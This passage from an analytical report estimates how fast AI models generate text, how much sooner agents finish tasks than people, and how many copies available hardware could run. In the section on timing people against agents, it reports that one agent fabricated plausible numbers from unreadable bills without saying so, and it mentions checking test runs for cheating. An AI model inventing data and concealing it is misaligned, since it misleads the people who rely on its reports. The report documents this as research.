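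Cerebras claims more than 4,400 tokens a second for each user on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. At that speed, each token takes about 230 microseconds. Even reading all 120 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take the system less than a microsecond. Memory bandwidth is no longer the main limit, so further gains have to come from shortening the steps within each layer and the delays between them. Cerebras says it has cut the delay between wafers from five microseconds to as little as two.

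Wafers have little memory for their price. Dean puts the cost of an earlier Cerebras wafer at $2 million to $3 million, compared with $40,000 for an H100. At those prices, the wafer provides about a hundred times as much bandwidth per dollar as the H100 but only about a hundredth as much memory. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters would fill 23 wafers, which would cost $46 million to $69 million, not counting the memory its copies need for their caches. An operator can recover that cost only by serving many customers who will pay for speed.

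A chip with the model wired into its circuits doesn't need to fetch the weights. Bajic describes one that produces 17,000 tokens a second. But the chip's owner can't install a better model on it, and designing and manufacturing a new chip takes months, about as long as leading developers now take to replace their models. The weights also take up silicon, so the method suits small models first.

### Running a smaller model

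Using a smaller model is often the easiest way to go faster. Erdil's rule of thumb is that time per token grows with the square root of a model's size, if the model uses all its weights for every token. Google's measurements for three versions of its PaLM model, which Epoch AI reproduces, fit this well. The best times per token were 4 milliseconds at 8 billion parameters, 13 at 62 billion and 32 at 540 billion. The number of layers affects speed more than their width does, because every layer adds another round of exchanges between chips. Some designs run the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, which can halve the number of exchanges.

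Developers can then train small models to do what only large ones did before. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.1 Terra With 50% Lower API Pricing, And Improved Capabilities* reports OpenAI's claim that Terra performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra at a tenth of the price per token. Terra also completed benchmark tasks more than three times as fast. A model can finish sooner by writing fewer tokens, so this result doesn't measure serial speed. Still, it suggests that users who can wait will get the same level of ability from a faster model, although the first model to reach that level may be slow.

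### Measured speeds in late 2026

OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware in August 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives the speed of this mode as up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, which implies that the standard service runs at about 54. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a post on Cerebras's website, says Ultrafast was 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as its Claude Opus 4.8 in Fast mode, based on speeds the testing firm Artificial Analysis had reported for the Anthropic models. Those two therefore ran at about 68 and 150 tokens a second.

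Some smaller models are even faster. The newsletter article *Cerebras* reports more than 1,000 tokens a second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a lightweight coding model from OpenAI. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) reports 2,100 to 2,500 tokens a second for Llama 3.3 70B on the CS-4 and up to 3,431 for Google's Gemma 4 31B on Groq's newer LPX hardware.

The table again takes human thought to run at 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second.

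| Model and service | Tokens a second | Speed relative to a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 6 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | 8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | over 80 | 10 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Fast mode | about 150 | 18 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 times |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras | over 1,000 | 120 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B on CS-4 | 2,100–2,500 | 250–300 times |
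| Gemma 4 31B on Groq LPX | up to 3,431 | 410 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B on CS-4 | over 4,400 | 520 times |

Most of these numbers come from companies with something to sell, and several are peak speeds. Of the speeds not marked "over", the lowest three come from dividing one claimed figure by another, so they could easily be off by a fifth or more. The models in the fastest rows are also much weaker than those in the first five. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token.

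Sol's 750 tokens a second is the most important figure here, because Sol was among the strongest models available when OpenAI announced it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI restricted this speed to a preview for selected customers, who were trying it for tasks such as coding, financial research and customer support. OpenAI's own engineers use it to read logs and check possible fixes when a service fails. The company is also buying more of the hardware. *Cerebras* describes a $10 billion agreement for 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028.

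### Have larger models cancelled out better chips?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei remarked that larger models tend to make AI slower and more powerful chips tend to make it faster, and that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out. This has held up fairly well on ordinary hardware. His example of a page in 20 seconds is about 33 tokens a second if the page has 500 words. The standard services of August 2026 ran at roughly 54 to 68 tokens a second, up to twice as fast, and their models were far more capable.

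GPT-4 wrote about 8 tokens a second in early April 2023, a few weeks after its release. Leading models are now six to eight times faster. Most of that increase came early, though, and it wasn't steady. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 ran at about 50 tokens a second soon after its release and later at about 20. Providers can change a model's speed at any time by changing how many copies share a batch, so it's hard to infer a trend from a few measurements.

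Better chips alone probably can't explain the steady speed. In Erdil's calculations for Epoch AI, each new generation of Nvidia hardware up to the H100 raised speed by about 25 per cent at the same cost per token. By his square-root rule, that would offset only about a 1.6-fold increase in model size, and a tenfold increase would take five generations to offset. Developers must have gained the rest of the speed in other ways, for example by using fewer of a model's weights for each token, storing them in fewer bits or drafting text with a smaller model. They don't publish enough to show how much each method contributed, or how much, if at all, the number of active parameters has grown.

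Ultrafast is an exception to this pattern. OpenAI and Cerebras say it made a leading model 14 times faster without making the model smaller, which no generation of ordinary chips has done. But this may be a one-time gain from moving the weights onto the wafer. Cerebras says its new system is up to twice as fast as the previous one. If the square-root rule also holds on wafers, a fourfold increase in model size between generations would cancel out a doubling in speed.

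## How much sooner an AI finishes a task than a person

A model that writes 12 times as fast as a person thinks can still take longer to finish a job. The time a task takes is roughly:

task time = (tokens written ÷ tokens a second) + time spent reading + time spent waiting for tools and people

Faster writing shortens only the first part.

### From tokens to minutes

When Epoch AI worked out how many digital workers OpenAI could run, it estimated that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. The estimate draws on tests by METR, a research organisation whose method METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. METR times skilled people on a set of problems and then checks whether AI can solve the same ones. At 100 tokens a second, writing that many tokens takes:

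100,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes

1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours

GPT-5 would therefore finish between 3.6 times faster and 2.8 times slower than the person. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks at a rate of about 30,000 tokens an hour. GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens, which offset most or all of its speed advantage. At the 750 tokens a second of GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode, the same number of tokens would take 2 to 22 minutes, which is 2.7 to 27 times faster than the person's hour.

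Epoch AI doesn't specify whether its range includes input tokens, the text a model reads. Including them could greatly change the result for an agent, which is a model running in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. After each use of a tool, the agent's software sends the model the whole history of the job again. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex over about eight months. The models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, a ratio of 294 to 1. Most of the input was old text that the servers had kept in a cache. The ratio was about 12.5 to 1 when counting only the input that the servers had to process afresh. *Tokenomics* (2026) found that input made up only 54 per cent of tokens when several GPT-5 agents worked together on small software projects.

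The table applies these ratios to Epoch AI's range. It covers only the time spent writing, at 100 tokens a second.

| If the range counts | Tokens written | Writing time | Compared with a person's hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only output | 100,000–1 million | 17 minutes–2.8 hours | 3.6 times sooner to 2.8 times later |
| Input too, at 54 per cent | 46,000–460,000 | 8–77 minutes | 8 times sooner to 1.3 times later |
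| Fresh input too, at 12.5 to 1 | 7,400–74,000 | 1–12 minutes | 49 to 5 times sooner |
| All input, at 294 to 1 | 340–3,400 | 3–34 seconds | 1,060 to 106 times sooner |

The top row fits Epoch AI's arithmetic best, since Epoch compares the range with the tokens GPT-5 generates each day and prices every token as output. The bottom row is hard to believe because an average request in Zhu and colleagues' data needed about 4,800 output tokens, more than that row allows for an hour of human work. The middle rows remain possible and would make the AI considerably faster.

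Chan and colleagues put a day of AI research at 500,000 output tokens, the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. At 100 tokens a second, writing that many takes 83 minutes, about a sixth of a researcher's eight-hour day. They allow a tenfold margin either way, so the writing could take as little as 1/58 of that day or as much as 1.7 times its length. However, the models wrote those tokens in the time available to them, whether or not they achieved as much as a researcher would in a day.

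Tasks vary too much for a single rate to convert a person's time into an AI's. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each. The longest run of a problem, measured in tokens, typically used about twice as many as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Experts' estimates of how long a problem would take a person predicted token use poorly. About 7 per cent of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Most of these tokens are input, so the totals don't translate directly into minutes, but they show that the work a model does on a problem is only loosely related to the time a person would need.

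### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a job that stays slow limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The rule that carries his name is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

How much sooner an AI finishes a task depends on how much faster it works and on what share of the original time can't be shortened. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, 20 per cent of which is spent waiting for tests, downloads and replies. An AI that thinks 50 times faster cuts the other 6.4 hours to under 8 minutes, but it still waits for 1.6 hours. It finishes in about 1 hour and 44 minutes, only 4.6 times as fast as the person. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only five times as fast.

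| Share of the person's time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 500 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 8.5 | 25 | 46 | 50 |
| 10 per cent | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 20 per cent | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Measurements of how much of an agent's time goes on waiting vary widely. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that coding agents spent an average of 39 per cent of their time running commands on the local machine, across three sets of tasks. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) put tool use at 13 to 48 per cent. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model accounted for 40 to 45 per cent of the time, partly because setting up the agent and its workspace took another 31 to 48 per cent. But in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model took 71 to 98 per cent. The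 type of work explains part of the difference, since an agent that analyses a small table of data waits less than one that tests a large program. The same tools also take up a smaller share of the time when the model is slower.

These figures are shares of the agent's time, but w in Amdahl's formula is a share of the person's time. Suppose an agent thinks six times as fast as a person and spends 39 minutes of a 100-minute job waiting for tools. A person using the same tools would need 366 minutes to think and 39 minutes for the tools, or 405 in total, so w is about 10 per cent. The agent finishes the job about four times as fast as the person, and faster thinking could raise that to at most about ten times. If the agent's model sped up by a factor of 14, as OpenAI claims for Ultrafast, the job would take the agent 43 minutes instead of 100.

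A few very slow operations cause most of the waiting. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the 4 per cent of tool calls that lasted more than a minute took up 85 per cent of all tool time. *SPORK* (2026) found that in one test of web research, the typical tool call took 1.2 seconds and the slowest 5 per cent took 70 seconds or more.

The model's own time also includes some waiting. A typical Codex step began with a delay of about 3 seconds, and then the model wrote about 61 tokens a second. At that speed, the 214 tokens of a typical step take 3.5 seconds to write. If the model wrote them 14 times faster but the initial delay stayed the same, the step would be only about twice as fast. Over an average request, which took 4.3 minutes, the agents wrote roughly 18 tokens a second, about twice Epoch AI's figure for human thought.

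The law assumes that a faster worker waits as often as a slower one, which may be wrong. METR finds that agents often write a program in one go where a person would write and test it in stages, and that agents need to look up fewer things. An agent that runs half as many tests spends half as long waiting for them.

### Timing people and machines on the same work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, contains the best-known comparison of AI and human working times. It uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a revenue forecast or an engineering design. On 220 of these tasks, experienced professionals needed 404 minutes on average, by their own estimates, which other professionals checked. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes. By this simple comparison, it was 90 times as fast and cost 1/474 as much. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill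 at office work* (2025) reported OpenAI's summary that leading models were about a hundred times faster and cheaper, along with the caveat that this leaves out the human work a real job would need.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the effect of that work. An expert needed 109 minutes to assess a result, and graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human professional's in 39 per cent of comparisons. If the expert checks the model's attempt and redoes the task whenever it isn't good enough, the average time is:

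4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes

An expert who checks GPT-5's answer, and does the task themselves if it isn't good enough, finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. The cost advantage falls to a factor of 1.18. If GPT-5 answered instantly, the speedup would rise only to 1.14. If every answer were good enough, the expert would finish 3.6 times as fast and spend nearly all the remaining time checking.

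| Model | How often graders preferred its work | Speed, run time only | With checking, one try | With checking, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5 is the slowest model in the table but saves the most time. It took over three times as long per task as GPT-4o, but it produced usable work much more often. Inference scaling trades longer run times for better output, so comparing run times alone would make it look like a step backwards.

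The calculation with checking probably understates how much time AI saves. It treats any answer that graders didn't prefer as a failure, although a second group of experts most often rated GPT-5's losing answers as acceptable but weaker. It also assumes that the expert then starts from scratch, and leaves out the time spent checking a human colleague's work. But the tasks favoured AI by coming with clear instructions and all the necessary files, and GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were shorter. The calculation also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures.

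For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded people and AI agents at work instead of asking people how long tasks took. They hired three qualified people for each of 16 computer tasks, including data analysis, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agent systems. Where both succeeded, the agents were about 8.5 times as fast, taking 88.3 per cent less time. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower. When an agent couldn't read some scanned bills, for example, it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it.

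METR gives a similar but vaguer figure, that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete. It doesn't publish exact times because they depend on which company runs the model and how the tester sets up the agent. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how fast it works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a 50 per cent horizon of two hours to mean that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours, whether the model itself needs ten minutes or a whole day.

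In RE-Bench, published by Wijk and colleagues at METR in 2024, whether AI agents or human experts did better depended on the time available. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high with a total of 32 hours over several attempts. The agents could generate and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they made worse use of extra time. Later agents can manage much longer tasks, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. People may therefore no longer lead at eight hours, but they could still overtake agents on longer projects.

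### Failed attempts and human checking

A speed-up measured only on successful tasks leaves out the time an agent spends on failed attempts, which can take longer than successful ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested coding agents on bugs that require changes in several places. Codex wrote 156 per cent more tokens on failed repairs than on successful ones.

Suppose that when an agent succeeds, it finishes a task 8.5 times as fast as a person, but half its attempts fail, and each failure takes 2.56 times as long as a success. There will be on average one failure per success, so even if an automatic test immediately shows which attempts worked, the agent will be only 2.4 times as fast as a person overall.

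Even this assumes that trying again helps, which it often doesn't. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, and failed every time on another third. When the agent always fails, its attempts only delay the person who eventually does the work. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved, and suggest that models can't reliably recognise a hopeless problem and stop.

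Checking also slows down people who use AI. Some of the workers Wang and colleagues hired chose to use it. Those who gave it individual steps worked 24.3 per cent faster than those who worked without it, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7 per cent slower, mainly because they had to check and repair the result. Only about three of the roughly dozen people who used AI gave it the whole task, so the 17.7 per cent figure is very weak evidence. Those three may also have been less skilled to begin with.

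Testing a new model at METR requires about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks down and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

### Nights, weekends and extra copies

An AI can finish a task sooner than a person without thinking any faster, because it can work nonstop for 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a person with a 40-hour week. This makes no difference for a task the person could finish in a morning. A person who starts a 40-hour task at nine on Monday and finishes at five on Friday takes 104 hours, including nights. An AI working at the same speed takes 40 hours, so it finishes 2.6 times sooner. The advantage reaches 4.2 times only on projects that last many weeks. An AI that also thinks six times faster could finish such a project about 25 times sooner, if it never has to wait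 for anything.

Most long projects involve waiting for people. An agent that asks a question at six on Friday evening may get no answer until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. Half of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded contained only one user request, but the average was nine, and the longest 1 per cent had at least 137. A faster agent reaches its next question sooner, so it spends a larger share of the project waiting for answers.

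Several copies can also share one task if its parts don't depend on each other. METR tries to choose tasks that people can't easily split. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system is harder to split because each repair reveals the next problem. *SPORK* reports that only 15 to 25 per cent of tool calls in two common tests could run at the same time as the previous call.

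Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used all three advantages. A port moves existing software to another programming language or type of computer. Sumner, the only engineer on the project, used about 50 AI workflows to port 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. If a line averages ten tokens, a single copy writing 100 tokens a second could have typed the finished code in about 15 hours, so most of the 11 days must have gone to other work, such as reading, testing, fixing errors and rewriting. Porting suits this way of working better than designing new software does, because copies can translate many files separately and compare the results with the original program.

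The table shows which advantages each comparison includes. "Faster work" covers both quicker thinking and taking fewer steps.

| Comparison | Faster work | Continuous work | Several copies | Failures and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per human hour, from Epoch AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| GDPval, run time only | Yes | No | No | No |
| GDPval, with checking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, successful tasks | Yes | No | No | No |
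| METR, "several times faster" | Yes | No | No | No |
| RE-Bench | Yes | No | Partly, at 32 hours | Failures lower the score |
| Port of Bun | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

RE-Bench's 32-hour result partly reflects the benefit of extra copies, because it adds up the time of separate attempts that could run side by side. The port of Bun reflects all of the AI's advantages together, but no human team did the same port, so nobody can calculate how many times faster the AI was or how much of its speed came from each advantage.

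### When experiments set the pace

The gains are smallest where the work is mostly waiting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) timed an agent that does AI research by itself, in sessions of up to several hours. Experiments took 90 per cent of its time, so even a model that responded instantly would have made it only 1.11 times as fast. The same paper found that an agent operating ordinary desktop software spent over 70 per cent of its time waiting for the simulated desktop.

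Larger experiments take longer still. Suppose an AI company spends one month planning a new model and three months training it. Planning 50 times faster would shorten the project from four months to just over three, making it about 1.3 times faster overall. The company could use more chips to train faster, but only up to a point, because each update to the model's weights depends on the previous one.

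Physical work has similar limits, and the table above doesn't include any. Engineers usually test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it, and it doesn't harden sooner if the engineer works faster. Chan and colleagues give the example of vaccines. AI could speed up their design, but people would still have to manufacture them, distribute them and give them to each patient.

An AI that reasons better than a person may need fewer experiments, which could save more time than thinking faster between them. It might learn as much from one well-chosen experiment as a person does from five, or replace an experiment with a simulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI developers could repeatedly improve a model they have already trained, or find methods that need less training to reach the same ability. They consider it unclear how far either approach could go.

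## How many copies the available hardware could run

An AI that takes as long over a job as a person does could still do the work of a whole profession, if its owner could run enough copies of it. Most estimates of how many that might be use the same division:

human-equivalent workers = tokens the hardware can produce in a day ÷ tokens per human workday

Suppose a fleet of chips can produce 10 trillion tokens a day, and the AI needs a million tokens to do what a person does in eight hours. The fleet can then do the work of 10 million people, as long as there are enough separate jobs to keep every copy busy.

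### Why training hardware can run so many copies

A developer that has just finished training a model has enough hardware to run a very large number of copies of it. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training on a token takes about 6, because running the model forwards takes 2 and working backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust each weight takes another 4. The computation used to train a model on some amount of text could therefore generate about three times as much text.

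For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, training took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and each token takes 3.5 × 10^11:

3.1 × 10^23 ÷ 3.5 × 10^11 = about 900 billion tokens

A person who thinks 240,000 tokens a workday, 250 days a year, would need 15,000 years to think 900 billion tokens. If a newer model is trained on 10 trillion tokens, the computation used to train it could generate 30 trillion, or 500,000 years of human work. Developers finish the training in a few months by using thousands of chips at once.

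The model's size cancels out of this calculation because a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. The number of copies depends on how much text the developer trained the model on and how quickly. A developer that trains a model over a year needs fewer chips than one that does the same training in a month, so it can run fewer copies on them afterwards.

In practice the machines would run fewer copies than this, because generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Dean assumes that training uses about 40 per cent of that capacity and that serving customers uses about 10 per cent. At those rates, a training cluster could run only a quarter of the calculated number of copies. But a company also has chips that it doesn't use for training. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 44 per cent of its hardware for inference in autumn 2025, so switching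 the rest to inference would have more than doubled the number of copies.

### Counting from the training run

Tom Davidson used this reasoning in 2023 to estimate that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4. He took GPT-4's training to be 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days:

3 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 115 days = 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s

3 × 10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 10^12 FLOP a token = 3 million tokens a second

3 million ÷ 10 tokens a second for each copy = 300,000 copies

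Davidson's figure of 10^12 FLOP per token assumes that OpenAI followed the Chinchilla rule, DeepMind's finding that training compute is used most efficiently with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This implies 500 billion parameters. Outside analysts later said that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters but may use only a tenth of them for each token. That would cut the compute per token by almost two thirds and nearly triple the number of copies. Ten words a second, the speed Davidson gave in his interview, would lower the count to about 225,000.

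Davidson also made estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-6, which did not yet exist. He assumed that each would have ten times as many parameters as the model before it and train on ten times as much text. Training would take a hundred times as much computation, but generating a token would take only ten times as much, so the hardware used to train each model could run ten times as many copies as the previous model's hardware could. This gave an estimate of 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

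The hardware has grown quickly since then. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do about 70 training runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. By Davidson's method, that site could run about 20 million copies of GPT-4. GPT-5 probably has far fewer active parameters than the 5 trillion Davidson assumed.

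Davidson's 2023 report on the speed of AI progress gives a much larger number, 3 trillion AI researchers. It comes from a scenario in which training the first AGI takes 10^36 FLOP and the world's computers perform ten times that in a year. That would require more than 300 trillion H100s running at their 16-bit peak. The 3 trillion is what follows if AGI needs that much training, but no plausible number of today's chips could run that many researchers.

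Jacob Steinhardt applied the training method to 2030. He started from GPT-3's 900 billion tokens, which at 500 tokens a minute would take 3,400 years of thinking without a break. (The 15,000 years above allow for nights, weekends and holidays.) He then forecast a training run of 10^28 FLOP, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of text grows with the square root of the budget, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also four times larger than the rule recommends, so a better-proportioned model would gain another factor of four:

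3,400 × 180 × 4 = about 2.5 million years

Steinhardt lowered this to 1.8 million years because developers may run short of text. He gave even odds that the true figure would lie between 400,000 and 10 million.

These years measure an amount of work, and the number of copies depends on how quickly the hardware can do it. The same machines could run 1.5 million copies at human speed if the training run lasts 1.2 years, the longest Steinhardt considered likely, or 6.6 million if it lasts 100 days. He checked the result against customer demand. A company with a million people using its model at once must have the hardware for a million copies, and he thought a future version of ChatGPT could plausibly reach that level.

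By Steinhardt's scaling rule, the 2030 model would have about 8 trillion parameters. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which is 27 to 160 times fewer. A more capable model might need to be larger than GPT-5, but if it doesn't, Steinhardt's forecast of the number of copies is far too low.

### How much will each token cost?

In November 2024, participants in an AI safety course compared several ways of estimating how many of the first AGIs there would be. For three of their methods, they assumed that the developer would have only the hardware used to train the model. They assumed that the largest training run possible in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. Their estimates for 2030 range from thousands to billions, mainly because the methods are based on different assumptions about the computation needed for each token.

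The lowest estimate assumes that this computation rises in proportion to the training budget. If the ratio between the two is the same as GPT-3's, the developer could run between 8,000 and 90,000 AGIs, depending on how fast a human thinks. But the model would need over 100 quadrillion parameters and would train on no more text than GPT-3 did. Developers have greatly increased both model size and the amount of text, so this method is hard to justify, and the course participants themselves liked it least.

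The highest estimate assumes that generating a token takes no more compute than it did with GPT-4. It starts from an estimate, based on ChatGPT's traffic, that OpenAI was generating 9 million tokens a second. That is enough for 675,000 copies at Davidson's rate of ten words a second. Multiplying by the growth in training hardware gives 125 million copies in 2027 and 6 billion in 2030.

Aschenbrenner made the same assumption to reach 100 million human-equivalents. He pointed out that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, despite being much larger. If model size grows with the square root of the training budget, he argued, better algorithms might lower the cost of running a model by about as much as its larger size raises it.

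An estimate based on the number of chips falls between these extremes. In 2030, a leading company might have 102 million H100-equivalents and a model with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-4. An H100 can produce about 256 tokens a second with GPT-4, so the course participants assumed it would produce 2.56 with the larger model. The company's chips would then produce 261 million tokens a second, enough to run 20 million to 225 million AGIs. If future chips use half of their theoretical capacity instead of 15 per cent, the upper figure rises to 750 million.

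They also tried to allow for an AI that needs more tokens than a person to do the same work. They called this "capabilities per token" and set it at 0.1 for an AI that needs ten times as many. Their formula contains an error:

population = compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capabilities per token)

Putting 0.1 in the denominator would make a less capable AI's population ten times larger, so the term should multiply the compute instead. The table of results correctly lowers the population by a factor of ten, so the mistake affects only the formula. But the overall average, 61 million after removing the highest and lowest figures, combines estimates for different years, so it isn't a forecast for any particular time.

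One critic objected to the course participants' assumption that a developer would have only its training hardware. The owner of an AI that can do any remote job could earn income directly from rented chips, so it could outbid other cloud customers and keep expanding until AGIs ran on most of the world's chips. The participants had already argued that rivals would compete for the same hardware. The critic answered that if the rivals also have AGI, the chips will run AGIs whoever rents them. A government that feared theft could keep its AI on its own machines, though the critic expected this to delay the spread by only a few months.

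### A million fast copies in 2027

Dean's supplement to *AI 2027* forecasts that a leading company will have about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. The company would use only 6 per cent of them to run automated researchers. Running more would leave them without enough computing power for their experiments, which take up another 35 per cent. The 6 per cent would support about a million copies at 50 times human speed, according to Dean's summary.

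This number depends partly on two assumptions about technology. The first is that the company uses about 10,000 inference chips that didn't exist when Dean wrote in April 2025, each with as much memory bandwidth as 200 H100s. The second is that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming more capable, because automated AI researchers make it more efficient. The number of copies doing research in the scenario therefore depends partly on earlier automated research.

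The summary doesn't match the detailed forecast. Dean equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, or about 670 tokens, so a million copies would produce 670 million tokens a second. The table for the last quarter of 2027 has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or 258 million in total, which is well under half as many. The difference may arise because the summary describes the very end of the year and the table gives the average for the quarter. The two may also assume different human speeds, since 430 tokens a second is 50 times human speed if people think at 380 words a minute.

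Dean's calculation also shows how memory limits the number of copies. One of the new chips holds a 10-trillion-parameter model in 5 terabytes and has 11 terabytes left for the copies' caches. If each copy has 20,000 tokens in its context, 440 copies fit. An agent in the middle of a long job might have 200,000 tokens in its context. Its cache would be ten times as large, so only 44 such copies would fit. Each would run no faster than before, so the chip would do a tenth as much work in total.

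### What OpenAI could run

In October 2025, Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many tokens OpenAI could generate with the hardware it already had. One method starts from the 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for inference. Assuming that these ran at 5 to 30 per cent of capacity, they could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

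The other method starts from ChatGPT's traffic, which was about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. That growth suggested about 4 billion a day by September. Assuming 4,000 tokens per message, and adding 25% for companies that connect their own software to the model, gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. Google reported that its models processed about 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, so the estimate is at least plausible.

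The number of tokens GPT-5 needs to do a human workday's work is much less certain. If it needed 240,000, as many as a person thinks in eight hours, OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers. But its token use on METR's software tasks implies 800,000 to 8 million per workday, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. On some other tasks, such as translation, GPT-5 needs fewer tokens than a person would think while doing the same work. Allowing for both possibilities, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

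Seven million is over three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only a fifth of one per cent of the world's workers. The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, and the evidence also allows a workforce smaller than the population of many cities or nearly as large as that of the United States.

Chan and colleagues repeated the calculation in September 2026 for AI research alone. They divided 10^13 tokens a day, again for OpenAI, by their central estimate for a day of research:

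10^13 ÷ 500,000 = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers

The paper's tenfold margin in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million copies. The "at least millions" in its main text is the bottom of this range.

The 500,000 figure comes from RE-Bench runs that used 2024 models. Models that reason at length before answering have since become standard, and they often use many more tokens. If each researcher used 800,000 to 8 million tokens per workday, as GPT-5 does, 10^13 tokens a day would support only 1.25 million to 12.5 million researchers. This estimate is rough, because METR's software tasks differ from AI research and later models may use fewer tokens. Even so, a 2024 benchmark is a weak basis for estimating the number of future expert-level researchers.

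### The estimates on one scale

The estimates use different human baselines, and some count copies while others count workdays. The last column of the table shows each estimate recalculated from its token supply, at 240,000 tokens per human workday.

| Estimate | Published result | Assumption with the most influence | Recalculated workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4's training hardware | 300,000 copies | A token takes 10^12 FLOP | 1.1 million |
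| Steinhardt, 2030 | 1.8 million years of work, or 1.5 million copies | The model has trillions of parameters | 4.5 million |
| Aschenbrenner, about 2027 | 100 million human-equivalents | Tokens get no more expensive | 60 million |
| 2024 comparison, lowest method | 8,000–90,000 AGIs | Computation per token rises as fast as the training budget | 38,000 |
| 2024 comparison, chips in 2030 | 20–225 million AGIs | The model has 100 times GPT-4's parameters | 94 million |
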